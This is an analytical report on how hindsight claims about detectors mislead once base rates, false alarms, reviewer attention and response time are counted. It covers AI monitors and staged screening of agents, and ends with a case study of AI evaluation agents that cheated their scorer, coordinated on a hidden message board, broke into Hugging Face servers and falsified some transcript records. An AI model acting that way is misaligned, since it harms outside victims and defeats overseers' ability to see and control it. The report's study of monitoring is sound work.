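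A response can also come too late. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that affected more than six million people. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a high-priority alert came within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to respond properly, against a target of one hour. Its security centre was understaffed. A replay of this attack to test the detector would count the attack as detected within ten minutes.

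The Target and Capita cases are well known because the responses failed. An alarm that staff act on in time rarely makes the news, so these cases do not show how often responses fail.

### People miss what they rarely see

Analysts who look at every alarm may still fail to recognise the real ones, partly because they are so rare. The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking through a series of images were far more likely to miss a target when few of the images contained one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that, in later experiments, lowering only the frequency of targets has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%.

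Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these added, about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

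The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more cancers in the laboratory.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects did not reliably change, but people were much more reluctant to report one. The effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. An analyst who investigates one alarm after another and finds each one harmless is in a similar position. However, the small studies tended to report the largest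 effects, which suggests that publication bias has exaggerated the average. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Targets appeared in 2–5% of cases in most of these experiments, but real attacks are much rarer among security alerts. The effect may be stronger at such low rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a luggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

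Judging an alarm differs from searching a picture, but some evidence comes directly from alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups to judge simulated intrusion alarms. During training, 52% of the alarms were real for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on fewer real alarms caught fewer attacks and also made more false accusations. Caution alone would not explain the extra false accusations, and the group had probably seen too few real examples to learn from.

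Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms that the centre had received. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. This overall accuracy is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the attacks they recognised. They also knew that researchers were watching, and they did not have thousands of other alarms waiting.

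### Multiplying the five links

Suppose a replay test shows that a detector raises an alarm on 90% of past attacks. The table below adds the other four assumptions behind a hindsight claim, with invented but plausible values. Each probability applies to attacks that passed all the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance | Attacks still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The detector covers the place where the attack happens | 0.9 | 90% |
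| It raises an alarm | 0.9 | 81% |
| Someone reviews the alarm | 0.5 | 41% |
| The reviewer judges it to be real | 0.7 | 28% |
| The response comes in time and works | 0.8 | 23% |

The organisation would stop 23% of attacks, about a quarter of the replay's figure. A perfect detector would raise the share stopped to only 25%, while enough staff to review every alarm would raise it to 45%.

But the links affect each other, so an organisation can't always improve one without changing the others. Suppose the detector raises 100 alarms a day and staff can review 50. If the operators lower the threshold so that the detector catches 97% of attacks but raises 200 alarms, staff can review only a quarter of them. If staff also become more sceptical and recognise 60% of the real ones instead of 70%, the organisation stops only 10% of attacks. If the operators instead raise the threshold so that the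 detector catches 80% of attacks with 50 alarms a day, staff can review them all. If they then recognise 75% of the real ones, the organisation stops 43% of attacks, the most of the three settings, even though this setting has the worst replay result.

Multiplying averages can also mislead because some attacks are easier to stop than others at every step. Suppose half of all attacks are conspicuous. The detector flags all of these, and staff review 90% of the alarms and recognise 90% of those. For the other half, the figures are 80%, 10% and 50%. The averages are still 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, as in the table, but the organisation now stops 58% of conspicuous attacks and 3% of quiet ones, or 31% overall. Multiplying the averages gave 23%, which is too low for attacks overall and far too high for quiet ones.

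The main objection to the calculation is that an attack may raise several alarms. The table assumes a 35% chance that someone reviews and believes any given alarm. With three independent alarms, the chance that someone reviews and believes at least one is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%, and the organisation would stop 47% of attacks. But independence is doubtful, because an analyst who has dismissed one alarm as harmless will probably dismiss the next one like it. Target had several alerts about the same server, and none led to a response.

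Organisations can measure the later steps between an alarm and a response. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting artificial attacks into a security operations centre's data and scoring the analysts' reports on them. Its experiment compares two configurations that show analysts the same alerts about the attacks but different numbers of irrelevant alerts, so a difference in how many attacks they identify would be due to the irrelevant alerts. A centre could use the same method to test whether a new detector helps its analysts or only gives them more alerts to read.

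### Whether AI triage removes the bottleneck

An AI model can examine every alarm at any hour and does not get bored. If human attention is the scarce resource, the model could raise the third link from 0.5 to almost 1. Even an imperfect model could be an improvement, because the human reviewers in the table recognise only 35% of the attacks that the detector flags.

There is good evidence that software can do much of this work. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that combines alerts from different detectors at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks with two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. If the attacks were independent, this would support a detection rate above 99.5%. But the test could include only attacks that the company knew about. The 592 probably include failed attempts, since the Illinois centre had only 11 successful break-ins in four years.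 The result shows that combining alerts can remove nearly all the noise around known attacks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that analysts overlook.

Newer systems also carry out investigations. *CORTEX* (2025) uses several language-model agents that divide up an analyst's work and look up evidence with tools. It cites other automated systems whose developers report much less work for staff and few missed attacks. One of these, AACT, imitates analysts' past decisions and closes alarms that seem benign. A system that learns this way may also learn the analysts' mistakes. If they have dismissed a certain kind of attack as a benign trigger, it will tend to do the same, and more quickly. Language models have improved since 2025, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) still treats failed investigations as a problem to solve.

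An AI reviewer is also a detector, so its false positive rate matters too. If it examined all 75,000 daily alerts at the Illinois centre and wrongly escalated 1% of the harmless ones, the staff would receive about 750 false alarms a day, nearly the 864 they could examine if they did nothing else. At 0.1%, they would receive about 75, which is manageable. Staff would also have to audit a random sample of the alarms the AI closes.

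Suppose the AI reviews every alarm and escalates 90% of the real ones, and analysts, who now have far fewer alarms to review, recognise 90% of those. With the other values unchanged, the organisation stops 52% of attacks instead of 23%, which is a strong argument for AI triage. Even perfect triage couldn't raise that figure above 81%, because triage can't help with attacks that the detector doesn't cover or fails to flag.

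Faster triage also saves little time if the alarm then waits for someone with the authority to act. An organisation could let software respond by itself, as the Illinois centre does when its router blocks an address. A wrong block there may inconvenience one researcher, who can ask the staff to undo it. Wrongly disconnecting a retailer's tills in the week after Thanksgiving could cost millions. Companies are therefore likely to automate first the responses that do little harm if mistaken and are easy to reverse, and to keep a person in charge of the ones that could stop a serious attack.

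## When many false alarms are worth their cost

Doctors offer mammograms even though, in the textbook example, fewer than 8% of women with a positive result have cancer. A second test does little harm compared with a missed cancer. Low precision alone is therefore not a reason to reject a detector. The decision depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much benefit a correct alarm brings.

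### The cost rule

Suppose that reviewing an alarm costs c, and that reviewing a real one averts a loss of L on average. If an alarm has a probability p of being real, reviewing it averts p × L on average, so the review is worthwhile if:

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If a review costs $50 and averts a $1 million loss when the alarm is real, reviewing is worthwhile as long as p, the probability that an alarm is real, is above 1 in 20,000. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that catches every intrusion but has a false positive rate of 1 in 100 raises 500 false alarms for each real one. Reviewing all 501 costs about $25,000, far less than the $1 million loss it averts.

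L is less than the damage an attack would do, because reviewing a real alarm doesn't always stop the attack. If reviewers recognise 70% of real alarms and the response works in 80% of those cases, L is $560,000 for an attack that would cost $1 million. L should also be an average over all the attacks the detector would flag. After a breach, people tend to use the damage from that breach, which is probably well above average, since costly attacks are the ones that become known. If the average loss averted were $20,000, the same 501 reviews would cost more than they saved.

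Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this reasoning to a detector similar to one from the DARPA test. They assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At the test's base rate of about 6.5 intrusions per 100,000 sessions, operators should respond to every alarm. They should ignore alarms only if the base rate is below 6.7 per 100 million. If it is above 0.7%, they should treat every session as an intrusion, because even a session without an alarm is too risky to ignore.

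Companies rarely publish what their mistakes cost, as Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge, so L is usually a guess. A rough guess is often enough, because a tenfold error in L matters only if precision is within a factor of ten of the limit.

The rule also helps operators choose a threshold, provided they compare the extra alarms with the extra catches. In Young's network, lowering the threshold to catch the tenth attack added 201 alarms. At $50 per alarm, catching that attack costs $10,050. The average over all ten attacks is only $1,545 per catch, which makes the lower threshold look much cheaper than it is.

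### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule assumes that an organisation can always pay for another review. If staff can review only 100 alarms a day, each review takes the place of another, and its real cost is the value of the best alarm left unread. Staff should then rank alarms by p × L and work down the list until they reach that limit. An alarm with a 1% chance of averting a $10,000 loss is worth $100, while one with a 0.1% chance of averting a $1 million loss is worth $1,000 and should come first. If some reviews take longer than others, staff should rank alarms by p × L per hour of review.

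Ranking alarms by score can make a noisy detector useful. Suppose a detector in Axelsson's installation catches every intrusion at a false positive rate of 1%, and 70% of them at 0.1%. At the 1% rate, it raises about 1,000 alarms a day. Staff who check the 100 highest-scoring alarms will reach about 70% of the intrusions, compared with 10% if they pick 100 at random.

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, used ranking to answer critics of American proposals to search personal records for terrorists. The Association for Computing Machinery had calculated that monthly screening of the whole population with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and his co-authors replied that this calculation treats each month's mistakes as largely independent, which may inflate the figure as much as tenfold. They also objected that critics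 assumed a system would make a single yes-or-no decision about each person without considering anyone else. A system could instead rank people, then rank them again using their links to others. In a simulation, this greatly improved accuracy and reduced the data needed in later rounds. But they called their model extremely simple, and the simulation did not test the method on real terrorists.

Attackers can also exploit a fixed alarm budget by setting off hundreds of high-scoring alarms as a distraction, or by keeping their own activity's scores just below those of the alarms that staff have time to read.

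### When an alarm stops work or accuses someone

Some alarms trigger an action before anyone has reviewed them. If a false alarm causes harm worth H, the rule becomes:

p × L > c + (1 − p) × H

Suppose an alarm automatically halts a computing job, and halting a harmless one costs $5,000. With the other figures unchanged, p must be above about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20,000. An organisation can therefore have good reason to review an alarm but not to act on it automatically.

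False accusations are harder to price because the harm falls on someone who gains nothing when a real culprit is caught. At the polygraph's low threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who fails. If catching a spy averted a loss of $1 billion, the test would be worthwhile by the formula even if it did almost $5 million of harm to each of those employees. Many people would reject that trade, and adding up money cannot settle the question. The agency can, however, reduce H, for instance by treating a failed test as grounds for a discreet check rather than suspension.

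A fairly high false positive rate can be acceptable if each false alarm causes little disruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a harmless session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. That would be intolerable if every alarm ended the session, but the agent instead receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

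### When false alarms wear down attention

Each false alarm may also make reviewers less likely to recognise the next real one, but the evidence is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, volunteers at an American university judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer and had a median precision of 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first, but it did not miss significantly more attacks. The effect may appear only when real alarms are even rarer, since another experiment found that people missed more malicious emails when 99% were harmless.

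Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve a coding agent's actions one by one. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. But real users approve 97% of the agent's requests, so careless approval is probably common outside the study too.

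If the decline from 17% to 5% is spread evenly over 50 requests, each request lowers the chance of catching a later danger by about a quarter of a percentage point. If one session in 1,000 contains a dangerous command that would cost $1 million, each earlier request adds about $2.40 in expected losses, which is probably far more than the few seconds spent answering it are worth.

People may also fail to follow the cost rule. In earlier experiments, operators who were told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it about that often. But if an alarm is worth answering at all, the best policy is to answer it every time. The experiments did not test a precision of 1 in 500, but staff who answered only 1 in 500 alarms would miss nearly every attack. A detector that is worthwhile under the cost rule therefore needs reviewers who know why they are reading so many false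 alarms, or software that screens most of them first.

### Staged review

In staged review, a detector that is cheap to run examines every case and passes the few it flags to a more expensive detector. People then review the cases that the second detector also flags. Suppose an AI company has ten million agent sessions, 100 of which contain sabotage. Each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of the sabotage cases it examines.

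| Sessions still flagged | Harmless | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Before any screening | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| After the cheap detector | 100,000 | 90 |
| After the costlier one, if errors are independent | 1,000 | 81 |
| After the costlier one, if it repeats half of the false alarms | 50,000 | 81 |

If people then recognise 80% of the 81 real cases, the company catches 65.

If the two detectors' errors are independent, staff review about 13 sessions for each real case, at a cost of about $670. If the costlier detector repeats half of the cheap one's mistakes, they review over 600, at a cost of about $31,000. Both costs are worth paying if catching a real case averts a loss of $1 million. But if a review takes an hour, 50,000 reviews would keep 28 people busy for a year, so the company may run out of reviewers long before further reviews stop being worth their cost.

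Staging can be a mistake. Compared with sending all the cheap detector's alarms to people, adding the costlier detector saves at most 99,000 reviews, or about $5 million, but misses nine real cases worth $9 million. It would pay for itself only if it missed no more than about five of the 90 real cases. The company should still use it if it can't find enough reviewers, or if the reviewers would become inattentive.

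Ulvila and Gaffney's formulas show the same trade-off for two independent detectors that both examine every session. The table uses their base rate and cost ratio. It gives the total cost of mistakes per 1,000 sessions, with the cost of responding to one false alarm set to 1.

| Respond when | False positive rate | Detection rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 32.6 |
| Both raise an alarm | 9 in 100 million | 36% | 20.9 |
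| The better one does | 15 in 100,000 | 72% | 9.3 |
| Either does | 75 in 100,000 | 86% | 5.3 |

Responding only when both alarms fire nearly eliminates false positives, but it costs about four times as much as responding when either fires, because it misses more intrusions and missed intrusions are so expensive.

AI companies already use staged review widely, mainly to save on computing costs. *Exstill* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described using it to screen traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activations, to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth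 of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Harmless traffic largely determines the cost of a staged system. In *StepShield* (2026), simple rules screened the steps taken by AI agents and sent the doubtful ones to a language model. Raising the share of rogue activity from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps sent to the model by only 1.8 percentage points, from 25.1% to 26.9%.

Anthropic has published error rates for its monitor for coding agents, which also has two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check that reasons about the flagged actions reduces this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as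 one the user had consented to.

In the figures for real cases, the slower check avoids 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions but misses about 10 more of every 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the slower check is the better choice as long as a dangerous action does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false block. Such a limit on harm is plausible for a deleted working file but not for a deleted production database.

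### When both stages make the same mistakes

How many false alarms survive both stages depends on the correlation between the detectors' errors. If each has a false positive rate of f and the correlation is r, the share of harmless cases that both flag is:

f² + r × f × (1 − f)

With ten million sessions and a rate of 1%, there are 1,000 false alarms if r is 0 and about 50,000 if r is 0.5.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two monitors' errors were that correlated, about 56,000 false alarms would remain. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07, which would leave about 8,000. However, the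 smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. These correlations come from comparing answers, and monitors with a 1% false positive rate may behave differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, have more strongly correlated errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested staging on text grading. When one cheap model was confidently wrong, language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with ideal thresholds, passing doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, so staging mainly saved money.

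The best remedy is to use detectors that work differently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe with a separate language model to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Their scores were less similar than those of two language models, and they worked better as a pair. In a month-long silent run on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. New information also helps. If two detectors that read the same log both flag an accountant's night-time login, a phone call to the accountant will probably show whether it was legitimate.

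The detection rate falls less when both detectors miss the same attacks. If the second detector missed only attacks that the first had already missed, all 90 real cases in the example would reach the reviewers.

### Waiting for more alarms

Staff can also wait to see whether more alarms follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this as a middle way between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. It calculates how long to wait and derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than some common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms. Anthropic's limit of three blocks in a row is a rule of this kind.

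*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves, for its model of a network, that an optimal policy is to act once the probability of an intrusion, given all the alerts so far, passes a threshold. Suppose the odds that an account has been hijacked start at 1 to 10,000, and the detector checks it every hour with Young's error rates. Each alarm multiplies the odds by nine, and each hour without one divides them by nine. If wrongly suspending the account costs $5,000 and stopping a hijacker averts $1 million in losses, staff should suspend it once the odds reach about 1 to 200. One alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 1,100, so staff wait. If the next check also raises an alarm, the odds rise to about 1 to 120 and staff suspend the account. If it doesn't, the odds return to 1 to 10,000.

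Waiting for a second alarm costs little money if the hijacker does damage slowly. If the odds of a hijacking are 1 to 1,100 and a hijacker does $1,000 of damage an hour, an extra hour costs about $1 on average. But if he can copy the whole customer database in ten minutes, the second alarm comes too late. Staff who treat repeated alarms as independent will also act too soon against someone like the accountant.

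Staff can respond in steps, taking a mild measure on weak evidence and saving the most disruptive one for when an intrusion is likely. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender can take several measures in a fixed order. One is to revoke users' certificates, which recovers hijacked accounts. The last is to block all outside access, which stops the intruder but also the service.

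### The price of each catch

To show that a detector is worth having, someone who says it would have caught an attack also needs to report how many alarms it would have raised over a longer period, how much work it would have taken to review them, and how often it would have interrupted harmless activity. Suppose a company says its detector would have caught a breach that cost $1 million. Replaying the whole year's records at the same threshold produces 3,000 alarms and 20 mistaken halts. At $50 per review and $5,000 per halt, the alarms and halts would have cost $250,000 that year.

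Given the chances used earlier for reviewing an alarm, believing it and responding in time, staff would stop the breach only 28% of the time. The detector would then avert $280,000 in losses on average and barely pay for itself, whereas it would be an excellent purchase if staff were certain to stop the breach. If such a breach happens once every two years, the detector loses money. It is worth even less if the company already has another detector that would have caught the same breach.

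## OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks appear impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were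 involved.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI made three hindsight claims, each about a different detector.

### Classifiers for dangerous tasks

OpenAI's public products use classifiers to block potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the models. OpenAI says evaluations showed that these classifiers "would have flagged the high risk ExploitGym evaluation assistant completions as unsafe". It did not say how many completions (the text a model writes) it tested, what share the classifiers flagged, or whether any came from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also did not give a false positive rate.

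The claim is plausible, but a working classifier should also flag agents that do the task honestly, because ExploitGym asks for attacks. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the classifiers flagged them all, 3.5% of the flagged agents would have attacked Hugging Face. That is the base rate, so staff could not have used the alarms to tell which agents were misbehaving.

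OpenAI had switched the classifiers off to measure what the models could do without them. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but they would also have blocked much of the test. When the investigators first used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts, its classifiers also interfered with their work, and OpenAI had to give them access without the classifiers. The work was legitimate, so from the investigators' point of view these were false alarms.

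### A second model that reviews risky actions

The second claim comes from the replay test of auto-review, the model that checks agents' riskier tool calls. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI did not report how many runs it tested, how it chose them, who decided which actions were dangerous, or how many harmless actions auto-review flagged.

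This is better evidence than the classifier claim because the records came from the incident itself. OpenAI already used auto-review in its products, so nobody built it to fit this event. However, the company did not say whether it tested the July version or a later one.

One alarm may be enough if someone acts on it, so a monitor doesn't need to flag most of the dangerous actions. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder. A monitor that flagged only 1% of them would have raised about 176 alarms. But if auto-review had the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reports for its own coding monitor, and 20,000 agents each took 200 harmless actions that needed review, it would also raise about 16,000 false alarms. A coding product can ask the user about a doubtful action, but a large automated test has no user to ask.

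A monitor that reads actions also needs an accurate record of them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised which command they had run or altered a command's output. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its monitors ultimately read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

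OpenAI also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products. If such prevention makes misconduct 100 times rarer and the monitor stays the same, the odds that an alarm is real also fall by a factor of about 100.

### The monitor that reads agents' reasoning

OpenAI's third claim, quoted at the start of this report, is that the reasoning monitor it had deployed by late August would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running at the time. The monitor examines an agent's chain of thought and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and other misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, adds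 that the company's reasoning monitors had not run on these evaluations and that they were "very effective" in retrospective tests. Neither document gives a detection rate, a false positive rate or the number of runs in those tests.

OpenAI did not define the initial relevant activity either. The table shows how much warning an alarm would have given for different triggers and different definitions of the breach, based on the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

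| What might have triggered the alarm | Before Hugging Face's servers first leaked internal data | Before agents first ran commands on them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | 77 hours | 88 hours |
| First message on the new board, 8 July | 61 hours | 72 hours |
| Agents share Hugging Face passwords and keys, 10 July | 19 hours | 30 hours |

"More than a day" fits five of the six figures. It matters which one OpenAI meant, because on 9 July the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. An alarm on 8 July could also have prevented that takeover, but one on 10 July would have come after it.

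It is also unclear how far OpenAI had fitted the monitor to the incident. The company used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, which is sensible for its reviews of past runs. But it did not say whether the deployed monitor includes these improvements, or whether the monitor's instructions and threshold were finalised before it was tested on the incident. If the monitor was tuned on these agents' reasoning, its success on the same reasoning is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack.

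The biggest omission from OpenAI's claim is the number of alarms on ordinary research runs. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, so an agent that thinks about asking other agents for help may be doing nothing wrong. The first message on an earlier board, in May, only asked for a missing file. Most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program, and OpenAI acknowledges that cheating is hard to distinguish from a clever shortcut. A monitor sensitive enough to page someone about the first message on 8 July might therefore page them about many other things.

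OpenAI could apply the deployed monitor to every run from early July and report how many times it would have paged the security team. It probably has the records to do this, since its retrospective reviews covered millions of runs and it published charts of how often some kinds of misconduct occurred during training.

### Why an early alarm is still likely

Despite these gaps, the monitor probably would have raised an alarm before the breach, because the agents made little effort to hide their actions from people. When one agent found the message board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others noted that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably beyond the scope of their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often planned to deceive the automated scorer but rarely thought about evading people. The agents also seemed uninterested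 in altering their chain of thought, which the monitor reads.

The monitor would have had many chances to flag an agent. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, and more than two days before the breach, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of those agents, and its errors were independent, it would have had a 93% chance of flagging at least one.

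The monitor's errors would not be independent, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model and wrote about the board in similar ways. A monitor that mistook one agent's messages for legitimate teamwork might make the same mistake about all of them. But to miss the attack, it would have to keep making that mistake as the agents began sharing stolen passwords and planning the attack. By the attack's peak, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours had joined in.

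People had also noticed similar behaviour without a special monitor. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. An AI model instructed to look for such behaviour should be able to find it too.

### What outside investigators could check

No outside investigator has published a test of the three claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but it did not say whether the monitoring results were among them. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

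*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the whole arrangement. Three people had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts, and the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they saw. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit. But more data of the same kind would not have let them check the monitor, because OpenAI had selected the roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the intrusion. Investigators could use these transcripts to measure how often a monitor catches misbehaving agents, but measuring its false positive rate requires transcripts of agents that behaved well.

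The investigators' work gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all their transcripts for agents that had considered alerting people to the misconduct. It flagged ten, of which only three to six were real. At that false positive rate, about 0.3–0.5%, 20,000 runs would produce roughly 60 to 110 false alarms. Another search, for falsified commands, missed some known cases. OpenAI's monitor looks for different behaviour and may be much better, and ordinary transcripts may be easier to judge than these. Still, a strong AI model can make many mistakes when it looks for something rare in very long records.

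Regulators may not be able to get the missing figures either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's rules on reporting serious incidents apply to models on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was never released.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI claims the monitor would have given its staff more than a day's notice, but they had received three warnings much earlier than that.

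| Date | Warning | What happened next | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident do not know about the board | Over 6 weeks |
| 27 June | A security tool flags a port sweep | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | 2 weeks |
| 5 July | An alert follows a server outage, and staff open a security incident | Staff rebuild the server, and cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July | 6 days |

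The third warning is the most troubling. Staff investigated it and found that someone had gained administrator access to the server. They took the server offline and blocked the method they knew about, but those in charge did not realise that agents had been cooperating through a message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had regained internet access and built another message board.

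Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the test. That is true of the reasoning monitors, which were not running there, but other detectors raised alarms and people looked at them. Of the five links between an attack and a successful response, the one that failed on 27 June was judging the alarm to be serious. People could have misjudged an alert from another monitor in the same way.

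It is easy to judge the on-call staff too harshly, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and the people who supervise it probably see many suspicious-looking actions that are part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warnings, but OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the 27 June alert stood out. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its shorter account it wrote that they "should have".

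This defence is weaker for the other two warnings. The 5 July compromise was clearly real, and the team in May had seen forbidden internet access directly.

OpenAI's response to a fourth alarm suggests that a day's notice would have been enough if staff had taken the page seriously. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. A response at that speed to an alarm on 8 July would have come more than two days before the breach. Staff were still slow compared with the agents, which read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, before staff began stopping the runs.

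### Pausing work unless the alarm is false

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

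The new rule requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they could let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. This makes OpenAI's hindsight claim more persuasive, because a page on 8 July would have been much more likely to lead staff to stop the agents under the new rule.

But the rule depends on what staff count as a false positive. On 27 June the security tool correctly detected the port sweep, and staff knew which test had caused it. If they had regarded port sweeps as a normal part of a hacking test, they could have called the alert a false positive within minutes and let the run continue. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to make clear that an alert is a false positive only if the agent stayed within its permissions, whether or not staff can explain its behaviour.

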